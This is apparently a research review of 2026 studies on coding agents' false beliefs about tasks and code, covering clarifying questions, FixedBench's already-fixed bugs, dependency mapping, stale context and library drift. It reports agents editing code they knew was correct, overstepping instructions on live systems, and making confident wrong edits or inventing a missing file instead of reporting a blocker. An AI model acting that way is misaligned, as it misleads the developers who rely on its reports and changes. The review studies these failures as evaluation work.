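In *Ask or Assume?*, the pair using Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions on 68.8% of tasks and averaged 3.06 questions on each of those, or about 2.1 per task overall. It solved 14.6 more tasks per hundred than the agent that couldn't ask, which works out to about 14 questions for each extra task solved. If an answer takes a minute, the developer spends about a quarter of an hour per extra task, which is little compared with the time it takes to fix most bugs by hand. This rough estimate leaves out the disruption caused by the interruptions.

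Asking more questions doesn't always improve results. The same set-up with Kimi K2.6 asked about 7.6 questions per task, more than three times as many, but resolved exactly the same share of issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 got almost as much information from an average of 4.03 questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from 6.02. Sonnet explored the codebase first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

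Trinh and colleagues build the cost of questions into their score, Ask-F1. Precision P is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, recall R is the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and it scores 14.5%. After training with a closely related reward, Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, asked better questions and solved more tasks. During training, the model gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. A version trained only on database queries also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

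The timing of an agent's questions also matters. In the main SWE-Clar experiment, agents asked all their questions before coding. When they could keep asking while they wrote code, the pass rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused abandoned assumptions with current requirements. Scale Labs reports a similar weakness from its SWE-Interact benchmark, in which a simulated user starts out vague and reveals requirements as the work goes on. The best models solved roughly 50% of the tasks when they received everything in one message and 25% when they had to work with this user.

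This is compatible with the HiL-Bench finding that most gaps appear only once the agent has begun work, because an agent can explore without editing. Agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the workspace between questions, before they wrote any code. Together, the results suggest that an agent should explore first, ask about what it can't find, and start editing only when it has the answers. Some gaps will still appear only when the code runs, and for those, asking late is better than guessing.

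The rule above also implies that agents should ask more readily when a mistake would be serious. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for operating live software systems, reports that signs of how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect on whether agents overstepped their instructions.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

A bug report describes the software as it was when someone wrote it. Several users often report the same bug, and duplicates can make up as much as 49% of a project's reports. A developer may fix the bug under one report and leave the others open. An agent assigned one of the leftover reports starts with a stale belief, because the user's message describes a bug that no longer exists. The right response is to leave the code unchanged ("correct inaction").

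Gloaguen and Mündler used a benchmark, FixedBench, to test whether agents correctly leave code alone when it needs no change. They took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developers' fix to each before the agent started. The agent could discover this by checking, since the fix was the latest commit in the project's history and the environment was ready for running the tests. It could add tests or edit comments and documentation without penalty, but any other change to the code counted as a failure.

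Across five models, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone 65.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 36.5%, according to a summary of the results in *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (2026).

FixedBench doesn't measure how many of these changes broke something. When Gloaguen and Mündler had a language model classify Sonnet's failed runs, 87.1% included a change to fix a similar problem that the report hadn't mentioned, and 47.1% included an edit that had no effect on the program's behaviour. Even a harmless edit takes time to review and leaves unneeded code in the project.

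### Four wordings of the same task

The researchers gave the agents the same bug reports with four different sets of instructions. The table shows how often each agent correctly left the code alone.

| Added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address this | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
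| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The third instruction, to try to reproduce the bug, made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini significantly worse, even though reproducing a bug is the obvious way to find out whether it still exists. Both agents improved a lot when the prompt also said that making no change was acceptable.

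Gloaguen and Mündler analyzed Sonnet's runs on tasks where the bug had already been fixed. When the prompt told Sonnet to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet recognized that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. In at least 14% of runs, it knew that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. When the prompt allowed it to change nothing, it recognized the fix about as often, in 81.0% of runs, and left the code alone in 80.5%. The researchers conclude that the important difference was what the agent took success to be. An agent that edits code it knows to be correct falsely believes that finishing the task requires a patch.

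When the agent received only the bug report, a false belief about the code was the more common problem. Of the runs in which Sonnet made needless changes, only 25.7% show it acknowledging that the bug was already fixed. In the rest, it apparently never realized this. It also looked for evidence less often when it made needless changes, checking the project's history in 31.4% of those runs, compared with 63.8% of the runs in which it left the code alone. A language model classified the runs with 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall against human labels, so these shares are approximate.

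The agents did worse when the fix was harder to notice. When Gloaguen and Mündler deleted the project's history and left the agent to set up the environment itself, correct inaction fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Permission to change nothing still raised these rates to 72.9% and 85.0%. In the easier conditions, they kept the prompt the same but added a ready-made test for the bug, which passed because the bug was already fixed. This raised correct inaction to 72.7% for Sonnet and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

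Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made no clear difference. Correct inaction rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error of about seven points.

Permission to change nothing also did not make the agents give up on real bugs. On the original issues, with no fix applied, Sonnet resolved 72.5% with the permission and 72.0% without it, while GPT-5.4 mini resolved 65.5% with it and 60.8% without it.

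### Partly fixed bugs

The permission has a downside when somebody has tried to fix a bug and failed. Gloaguen and Mündler took 150 issues and applied an incorrect patch to each, written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. The bugs remained, so the agents should have changed the code. The next table compares how often the agents left the code alone in these cases with how often they did so when the bugs had been fixed.

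| Code left unchanged | Bug fixed (correct) | Bug partly fixed (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, may change nothing | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, may change nothing | 88.5% | 93.6% |

Even without the permission, the agents left partly fixed code unchanged at least as often as fully fixed code. Sonnet resolved 8.7% of the partly fixed issues and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3%, compared with 27.3% and 24.4% of the same issues when nobody had touched the code. The permission lowered the rates for partly fixed issues further, to 6.0% and 2.9%.

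The two columns cover different sets of issues, and the partly fixed ones were harder, so small differences between the columns mean little. But inaction rose in both columns, and it would have risen only in the first if the permission had helped the agents tell a good fix from a bad one. The prompt seems to have made the agents more willing to do nothing whenever they saw signs of a fix.

These results also don't fully fit the idea of a general bias towards acting, because the same agents that change correct code do too little when they find a half-finished fix. They may assume that a recent fix works simply because it exists. Checking the project's history is associated with correctly leaving a good fix alone, but under that assumption it would mislead agents when the fix is bad. Gloaguen and Mündler didn't test this. Reproducing the bug isn't a complete safeguard either, because an agent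 that has misunderstood the bug report may write a script that repeats the misunderstanding.

Whether a team should use the permissive prompt depends on the bug reports it receives. For GPT-5.4 mini, the prompt prevented 28 needless edits per hundred fully fixed bugs, but it made the model wrongly do nothing in about 16 more cases per hundred partly fixed bugs. That tradeoff is good for a backlog full of duplicates but worse where failed repairs are common, especially if the agent can close a report without a human checking.

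### Why agents edit working code

Gloaguen and Mündler attribute the bias towards acting to training. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks successfully. Nearly all of the coding tasks require a change, so the model gets rewards for patches that work and has little opportunity to earn one by leaving correct code alone.

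The experiments fit this explanation. The agents often recognized that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway, and a sentence redefining success helped where extra reasoning didn't. But the experiments tested only finished models. None involved training a model on a different mixture of tasks to see whether the bias went away.

Some of the bias could come from training before reinforcement learning. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) relates it to a well-documented human habit of improving things by adding to them instead of taking something away. The habit shows up in the statistics of English text, and language models reproduce it in controlled tasks. A preference for adding differs from a preference for acting, since deleting code is also an action, but a model could learn either from human writing.

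The HiL-Bench training experiment shows that rewards can change a similar habit, the tendency not to ask questions, but not that rewards created it. A more direct test would run FixedBench on one model before and after reinforcement learning, and again after training that included bugs somebody had already fixed.

Newer models may also behave differently, but there appears to be no published FixedBench result for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) covers both models, but it identifies unneeded edits by comparing agents' patches with developers' patches. That comparison can't show how often an agent would leave the code alone when no patch was needed.

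## Wrong beliefs about how the parts of a codebase depend on one another

An agent can understand its task and still be wrong about the code, because it has usually read very little of it. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the files agents opened while working on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved, and no more than three in 88.0%. An agent that reads this little has to infer the rest of the code from file names, search results and what the model learned in training about similar projects.

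That is often enough to fix a bug. To find out how much agents rely on nearby clues, Li and colleagues rearranged the projects without changing what the programs did. They routed imports through chains of intermediate files, hid the file that needed fixing among decoys, and moved constants into separate data files. Average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, even though the agents opened almost three times as many files. Few real projects have such an awkward layout, so the drop is better evidence of how agents navigate code than of how often they fail in ordinary work.

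### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph maps which parts of a system, such as files, rely on which others. An edge from A to B means that A relies on B, so a change to B can break A. Before editing B, an agent needs to know every part that relies on it.

Suppose a small billing program contains these files:

- `steps.json` lists the processing steps in order: "tax", then "total".
- `registry.py` reads that list, loads the modules with those names, and passes the result of each step to the next.
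- `tax.py` works out the tax in euros.
- `total.py` adds the tax to the price.
- `test_tax.py` imports `tax.py` and checks its results.

A user asks the agent to make `tax.py` return cents. The agent looks for files that import `tax.py` and finds only the test. It updates `tax.py` and the test, which passes. But `total.py` still treats the amount as euros, so the program charges every customer a hundred times the correct tax without raising an error. The agent's search missed `registry.py` and `total.py` because they depend on `tax.py` without naming it in an import statement. Searching the whole project for "tax" would have turned up `steps.json`.

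### Mapping an unfamiliar codebase

Grigory Sapunov built the benchmark *Theory of Code Space* (March 2026) to measure how much of a dependency graph an agent can work out by exploring. A program generates small Python codebases that process data in stages, much like the billing program. Sapunov used three of them, with 27, 30 and 27 modules. Many files have uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`, and some are leftovers that the processing doesn't use.

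The agent can take up to 20 actions. It can list a directory, open a file, search for text, or read a function's signature and description without its body. A search returns only locations, so the agent has to open a file to see the matching code. After every three actions, the harness prompts the agent for its current map, and answering doesn't count as an action. The map includes the components, the edges between them, any constraints the agent has noticed, and the areas it hasn't explored.

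The generated codebases contain four types of edge:

- **Import:** one file has an import statement that names another.
- **Call:** one file calls a function in another when the program runs.
- **Registry:** a loader reads a configuration file and loads the modules it names.
- **Data flow:** the output of one module becomes the input of another.

Imports make up 150 of the 224 edges, so an agent that only follows import statements can't find the remaining third.

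Sapunov scores each final map by its precision, the share of stated edges that are correct, and its recall, the share of real edges that the agent states. F1 combines the two in the same way that Ask-F1 does for questions. The table also includes two simple scripts that use no language model. One opens configuration files and then follows imports, and the other opens files at random and records their imports.

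| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 |
| Script, configuration first | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| Script, random files | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.538 |

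Nearly all the dependencies Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed were correct, but it left out about half of the graph. In a codebase with 70 edges, its scores correspond to about 35 correct edges, at most one false edge and 35 missing ones. A developer who spot-checked the map would probably find no mistakes, but could go wrong by treating it as complete, for example by concluding that a function has no other callers because the map lists none.

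The random script beat four of the six models, partly because 20 actions are enough to open about half the files in such a small codebase. With only 10 actions, the random script's F1 fell to 0.056, compared with 0.175 for the script that started with configuration files.

### Which edges the agents missed

| Type of edge | Number in the three codebases | Found by GPT-5.3-Codex | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
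| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Import | 150 | 69% | 56% |
| Call | 39 | 15% | 15% |
| Registry | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Data flow | 16 | 31% | 0% |

Both models found every registry edge, the type that links `registry.py` to `tax.py` in the billing example. But only about a third of the registry edges GPT-5.3-Codex reported were real, while Claude reported no false ones. All three codebases come from the same template, and file names such as `registry.py` and `pipeline_config.json` hint at the dependencies much more clearly than those in a real project may.

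The overcharge in that example came from a data-flow edge, since `total.py` uses the output of `tax.py`. Claude found no edges of this type. It read the file that runs the stages but didn't open enough of the stages to trace what passed between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly overall but found half of these edges.

The low figures for calls may partly reflect real dependencies that the models labelled with the wrong type. A file that calls another file's function usually imports that file too, and an edge counts as correct only if its source, target and type all match. Sapunov found that 18 of the 40 false edges reported by Gemini 2.5 Flash were real relationships with the wrong type, and only two had no basis in the code.

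*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) notes that language models find it far easier to identify the functions that a piece of code calls than to find the code that calls it. When an agent opens a function, the names of the functions it calls are in its text, but its callers, which an edit to the function can break, could be anywhere in the project.

Agents don't work through the dependency graph systematically. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that an agent's latest tool output predicts where it will go next, but that consecutive steps are no closer together in the graph than expected by chance. The files an agent visits still form a connected region overall, so it can reach the right part of the codebase and miss some of the dependencies there.

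An agent that reads the right files can still miss some dependencies. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to list the files that a test uses when it runs, and checked the answers against recordings of real runs. Even when the context contained only relevant files, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 0.952 and a recall of 0.357. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best recall, at 0.558. These older models couldn't search or run anything, but irrelevant files can't explain what they missed.

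### Constraints hidden in the structure

An agent needs to know which dependencies are forbidden. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) quotes a real rule: "code in pgqueuer/core/ must not import from pgqueuer/adapters/". An agent that doesn't know this rule can add the forbidden import and still produce code that runs and passes its tests.

Sapunov planted 15 or 16 constraints in each generated codebase. Some forbid a direct dependency between two modules, some allow access to a module only through a particular interface, and some require data to pass through validation before it reaches a certain point. There is some evidence for each constraint in a test, the documentation or the structure of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.778 on these constraints, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.739 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.125.

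The models had all scored zero with an earlier version of the prompt, which asked for constraints in a form with fields such as "source" and "via" but didn't explain what to put in them for each type of constraint. Those zeros came largely from confusion about the form rather than ignorance of the constraints. The better scores also depend on lenient matching, which ignores differences in how a model writes a file path. Under strict matching, they are close to zero.

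Code can violate its own dependency rules, so an agent can't reliably infer the rules from the code alone. Ghimire and Damian turned 184 dependency rules from instruction files into automatic checks and found that the code already violated 33 of them on the day they were written. An agent that looked only at the code would see the forbidden imports and could reasonably conclude that they were allowed. New violations were rare, with 14 in 7,480 commits. Commits with signs of agent involvement broke rules more often than others (0.29% against 0.16%), but 14 cases are too few to show that agents are more likely to break them.

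### Choosing files and being given them

A poor map can mean that the agent opened the wrong files or that it misunderstood the right ones. Sapunov separates these causes by comparing normal exploration with three conditions in which the agent makes no choices:

- The agent receives the whole codebase at once.
- It receives 20 files, one at a time, which an oracle with access to the real graph has picked for having the most connections.
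- It receives everything that an agent saw in an earlier exploration, in the same order.

The differences in F1 give three gaps:

total gap = F1(whole codebase) − F1(exploring)

selection gap = F1(oracle's files) − F1(exploring)

decision gap = F1(replayed exploration) − F1(exploring)

A large selection gap would mean that the agent could have drawn a better map by picking better files. The decision gap measures the effect of having to decide what to do next, because the agent sees the same material whether or not it has to decide.

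Sapunov ran this comparison on GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One model produced a better map of the codebase when it explored the code, and the other when it was given the whole codebase. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to doubt that a context window large enough for the entire codebase would solve the problem for every model.

### Components that disappear from the map

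Sapunov asked for a map every three actions, so the results also show whether agents kept the correct edges they had found. Gemini 2.5 Pro's map had an F1 of 0.33 by its ninth action, but its next map left out 12 correct edges and its F1 dropped to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five components it had looked at most recently. In one codebase, Gemini 3.1 Pro's map lost all its edges before partly recovering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, never dropped a correct edge.

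The code didn't change during these runs, so the beliefs that the models lost had not gone out of date. Sapunov suspects that the unstable models took each request as an instruction to summarize the codebase afresh rather than update the previous map. If so, they may still have been able to use the information they left out of the new map. Keeping the earlier maps in the context helped some models but not others.

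Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested retention by checking what an agent did instead of what it reported. They stated sixteen rules once, then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent followed every rule throughout, over roughly 140,000 tokens of accumulated text. The models and tasks differed from Sapunov's, so both results can be right, but an agent that omits a component from a report hasn't necessarily forgotten it.

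The dependency map a model writes may therefore differ from the beliefs that guide its edits. The scores also depend on how the request is worded. On the same codebases, clearer instructions raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.564 to 0.676, but Claude's only from 0.639 to 0.664. A model that wrote that `registry.py` depends on the folder `stages/`, instead of listing the seven files inside it, got no credit for those files.

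Each model explored each codebase only once, and all three codebases follow the same architectural pattern. In a post about the benchmark, *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, Sapunov says this phase was meant to build and debug the benchmark, not to rank models. The low recall of most models is a more useful result than their exact ranking.

### From a missing fact to broken code

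*Theory of Code Space* doesn't ask agents to change any code, so it can't show whether a poor map leads to broken programs. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by controlling which facts an agent could obtain. They call the shortfall "coherence debt" and define it for an edit e as

D(e) = |C(e) \ (R ∪ K)|

An edit's debt is the number of facts it depends on that the model neither has in its context nor retains from training. For the change to `tax.py`, one such fact is that `total.py` expects euros.

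In the main experiment, a codebase contained eight groups of three files. The files in each group had to agree on one random value, which the agent could learn only by reading it in the codebase. Four hidden tests checked each group. The researchers removed the value from some groups and changed nothing else.

| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests passed, out of 32 (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

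Each missing value made exactly the four tests that depended on it fail. Each group had its own value, so a missing one had little chance of affecting other groups. In a real codebase, one wrong belief about a widely used function could cause far more failures.

The agents seldom stopped when a fact was missing. When the researchers removed all eight values, Claude Opus reported being blocked in all eight trials, Claude Fable in six of eight, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 never did, and produced a confident but wrong edit every time. In three trials, Haiku made up the missing file.

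Models can sometimes rely on what they remember about code instead of reading it, which helps explain why GPT-5 could solve so many issues after opening one file. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update code for a new version of Pydantic, a popular Python library, without letting them see any files. In 32 of 36 trials, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed the library's functions so that the models could no longer rely on memory, the models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials.

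The connection between knowledge and success is harder to show in real repositories. The researchers counted the files an agent had recently read that were directly connected to the edited file by imports. In 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, this count distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The models may already have known these popular projects, or import links may be a poor guide to which facts a particular fix needs.

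Refactoring, which changes the structure of code but not its behaviour, gives more direct evidence because it often requires matching edits in many files. In an audit of failed attempts, *RefactorPlatform* (2026) attributes 50.9% of failures on one benchmark to agents that made the right local change but didn't update the code that depended on it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that even the best model it tested missed call sites in a meaningful share of refactoring tasks.

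Some of these failures have causes other than wrong beliefs about dependencies. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) finds the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which often edited the core files correctly but left out call sites, configuration files and test data. It attributes this mainly to failing to carry out a plan across many files. As with Ark's rename, it's impossible to tell from the broken code alone whether the agent knew about the places it missed.

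### Supplying the missing edges

One remedy is to give the agent the dependency graph, much of which static analysis tools can extract without running the code. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted these dependencies into the code as comments, so that an agent opening a function would also see a list of its callers. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues for which GPT-5.1-codex identified all the functions that needed changing rose only from 61.9% to 63.1%.

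The comments mattered more on issues where they changed which functions the agent picked. Lin and colleagues took 80 such issues and gave the same repair agent the functions picked with and without the comments. It fixed 38 issues using the lists made without comments and 48 using the lists made with them, including all of the first 38. Lin and colleagues estimate that the gain would be about two percentage points across the whole benchmark.

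In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, a list of which tests cover which source files. Over 100 issues, the number of working tests that the agent broke fell by 407, from 562 to 155. Two issues account for 390 of that drop. In one, the agent broke 322 tests without the list and 12 with it. In the other, it broke 80 without the list and produced no patch with it. The number of patches that broke at least one test barely changed, from 26 of 86 to 25 of 74. The list seems to have prevented two large failures without making breakage less common.

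An agent may also ignore a dependency graph that it has to request. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave Claude Code a tool that lists a file's neighbours in the graph. Some tasks required files that a keyword search wouldn't find. For example, adding a parameter to a base class also meant changing a distant file that creates objects from it. On these tasks, the agent reached 76.2% of the required files without the tool and 99.4% with it. Paipuru didn't measure whether the agent's changes worked.

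Across all the tasks, the agent skipped the tool in 58% of trials, although the prompt told it to call the tool before editing. The agent never used the tool in 30 trials on tasks where chains of imports linked the required files, which the tool handles well. It used the tool every time on the hidden-dependency tasks, but only after Paipuru improved the prompt, partly by moving the instruction into a checklist at the end. Lin and colleagues saw little use of an optional graph tool in their pilot, which is why they put the links into the code itself.

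No available method recovers the whole graph. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) combines static analysis, which lists code that a change might affect, with language models that remove irrelevant entries. Its best version still missed many affected places, and the filtering sometimes removed correct ones. Lin and colleagues also tried adding configuration and data-flow links to the comments. This rescued only 15 of 500 issues on SWE-bench Verified, which may mean that such links seldom matter in that benchmark's bugs. They would matter a great deal in the billing program, because comments based only on imports, calls and inheritance would omit the connection through `steps.json`, and the agent would still believe that only the test used `tax.py`.

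## Knowledge of the code that has gone out of date

An agent can read the right file, understand it correctly and still be wrong about it when making an edit, because the file has changed since. Security researchers call the moment of reading the time of check and the moment of editing the time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that an agent normally assumes nothing changes between its actions, so it may act on a different state from the one it read.

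Suppose an agent observes a fact at time t₁ and acts on it at time t₂. The fact has gone stale if something it depends on changed during that interval. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of this is

P(stale) = 1 − e^(−λ(t₂ − t₁))

If a file changes once a week on average, the chance that it has changed since the agent read it is about 0.1% after ten minutes and 95% after three weeks. Real changes are less random than these figures assume, because an agent mostly edits files it has just read, and a colleague working on the same feature will probably be editing them too.

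When the agent edits a file, what it read there earlier is immediately out of date. Users also change the code: *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user changes to the repository in 59.0% of the sessions in the SWE-chat logs. It is also common for a second agent to be at work. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count in which 79.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request. Between sessions, an upstream project, whose code the team builds on, may publish a new release. What a model learned about a library in training goes no later than the end of its training data, which can be years before the agent uses that knowledge.

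### Search results that mix two versions

Some code-search tools return source code together with derived information, such as a list of the functions the code calls. If the tool reads the source from the current files and the calls from an index that it updates after each edit, the two can briefly come from different versions of the code. Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, calls the result mixed-revision code context.

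Suppose `tax.py` defines a function `get_tax`, and `invoice.py` calls it. An agent renames the function to `get_tax_cents` and updates both files. It then queries the search tool about `invoice.py`.

| | Call in the source text | Call in the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly old answer | `get_tax` | `get_tax` |
| Wholly new answer | `get_tax_cents` | `get_tax_cents` |
| Mixed answer | `get_tax_cents` | `get_tax` |

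The mixed answer describes a state the program was never in. The agent may search for a leftover call to `get_tax`, or restore the old function to support a call that doesn't exist.

An answer based entirely on the old version of the code is coherent, and the agent can see that its edit is missing and ask again. An answer that mixes old and new versions looks current because the source text includes the edit. The agent can't tell from the answer whether the tool combined two versions, made a mistake in its analysis, or found a real leftover call. Shi argues that a warning about the index doesn't solve this, because the answer still combines facts from different versions.

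Shi proposes that every fact in an answer must come from the same complete version. While the index is updating, the tool can make the agent wait, report that no answer is available, or return an answer based entirely on an old version. Shi's tool, Codetrip, stores a copy of the source text labelled with its version. It makes a new version visible only when the text, symbols and call graph are all ready.

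To test the rule, Shi made five kinds of edit to Gin, a web framework written in Go, and repeated each 30 times. Shi queried Codetrip immediately after each edit, then at short intervals until the new version appeared. When Codetrip combined live files with the last published index, it gave one mixed and one invalid answer in 150 trials, both within a millisecond of the edit. With the rule in force, it gave no such answers in 150 trials. A difference of two could easily be chance, so the rule's design is a better reason to trust it than this count. The index ended up correct in every trial, so checking only the final state would have missed both errors.

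Two other tools, CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp, gave mixed answers in all 30 trials of a rename. In the workflow that Shi tested, codebase-memory-mcp keeps its old index until somebody asks it to rebuild, so the problem can last indefinitely. Codetrip could typically give a complete new answer 0.75 to 1.2 seconds after the edit, and many agents take longer than that to write their next request. Shi didn't measure how much of this delay the rule adds. The trials didn't include a coding agent, so they don't show how often a mixed answer leads to a bad edit.

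### Code that a user changes during the task

Tan and colleagues built SWE-Touch to test how agents respond when a user's change conflicts with the task. For each of 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a separate agent tried to write a small, plausible edit to code that mattered for the fix. An edit qualified only if the tests failed both with the edit alone and with the edit combined with the developers' correct fix. When the agent under test reached that code, the harness applied the edit and sent a message from a simulated user, up to three times per task.

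Success fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Interruption alone doesn't explain the losses, because seven models lost an average of 7.2 points when the user's edits conflicted with the task, but their average changed by only 0.1 points when the edits were in line with it.

In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues audited, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Some agents may have missed the change, and others may have seen it and deferred to the user. The researchers also tested the messages and the edits separately on four models.

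| Change in success (points) | Message only | Silent edit | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

When the edit is silent, the agent has no message to defer to, yet MiniMax M2.7 still lost most of the points it lost when there was both an edit and a message. It apparently did not notice the change or question the code it found. Announcing the edit helped only GLM 5.1.

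Some agents noticed the conflict and failed anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 revised or removed the user's edit in 79.3% of its audited failures, and in 37.9% its replacement was wrong. Its score also fell by 10 points on 25 longer tasks from DeepSWE, although that sample is small. The edits were designed to interfere with the agent's work, so these losses don't estimate how much ordinary user edits would lower scores.

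### Notes about code that has since changed

An agent that resumes work in a new session may have only notes on what an earlier session checked. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) studies how to tell which of those notes are still true after an upstream release.

In the running example, `price_for("base")` and `price_for("vip")` take their rates from different entries in one table in `rates.py`. A session checks both functions and notes for each that it matches the upstream version. Suppose the next release changes only the VIP rate. All the files are still there, every import still works, and the program compiles. The note about the VIP price is now false, but the one about the base price is still true.

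A tool that tracks whole files would mark both notes as doubtful because `rates.py` has changed. Hsu and colleagues measured the effect in seven generated codebases, each with 96 behaviours like these. Nearly every behaviour imported something from a file in which at least one item had changed, so file tracking flagged about 88 of them. Only about 17 used an item that had changed. Even if file tracking catches all 17, its F1 is

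2 × 17 / (88 + 17) = 0.32

EA-Graph tracks individual table entries and pieces of logic. When a session verifies a claim about behaviour, EA-Graph stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact content the behaviour relies on. If a program refers to a value under several names, EA-Graph traces them to the original definition. In the next session, it recomputes the hashes and withdraws only the claims whose content has changed. If the release omits the new content, EA-Graph marks the claim "unprovable".

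In the experiment, each agent maintained a TypeScript copy of a Python program that it could read but not run. A new release changed about 18 data definitions, swapped two steps in one behaviour and left out three definitions. Each agent had to label every behaviour as unaffected, affected or unprovable. Some agents had EA-Graph, some had correct prose notes about all 96 behaviours, and some had no notes.

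| Median F1 over seven codebases | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EA-Graph | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| No notes | 0.286 | 1.000 |

With Haiku, EA-Graph beat both alternatives in all seven codebases, and prose notes were no more useful than no notes. Sonnet gained little from EA-Graph because it could often work out what had changed by comparing the new release with the values in its own TypeScript copy. Such comparisons may be harder in real projects, where values are not always written out so plainly.

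In 13 of the 14 sessions with EA-Graph, the agent reported exactly the list the tool gave it, so the experiment mostly tests the tool's hashing and whether the agents accept the result. In the remaining session, Haiku's reasoning led it to reject most of a correct list, and it flagged only 22% of the behaviours it should have. In another session, Haiku flagged all 17 correctly and then broke the TypeScript copy, which went from passing 520 of 576 tests to passing none.

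Finer tracking also depends on a complete record of what each behaviour uses. If EA-Graph has no hash for a value, a change to that value goes undetected, and any claim the change made false remains. The study didn't measure the overhead of the tracking.

### Libraries newer than the model

A model's knowledge of a library stops at the end of its training data, but the library keeps changing. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries from versions released after December 2023. In each change, developers had added, modified, deprecated or removed a function. The researchers asked 11 older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, to write an example using each changed function, then ran the code.

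With only a short note describing the change, the models took it into account in 74.64% of examples, and 42.55% of those examples ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Asking models to reason or review their code raised it by about 11 points, with the review contributing more. So having the correct fact in the context helps a great deal, but models still misuse it. Old habits explain only some of the failures to take a change into account, since 16.4% of them used the old function, while 42.1% left the new one out.

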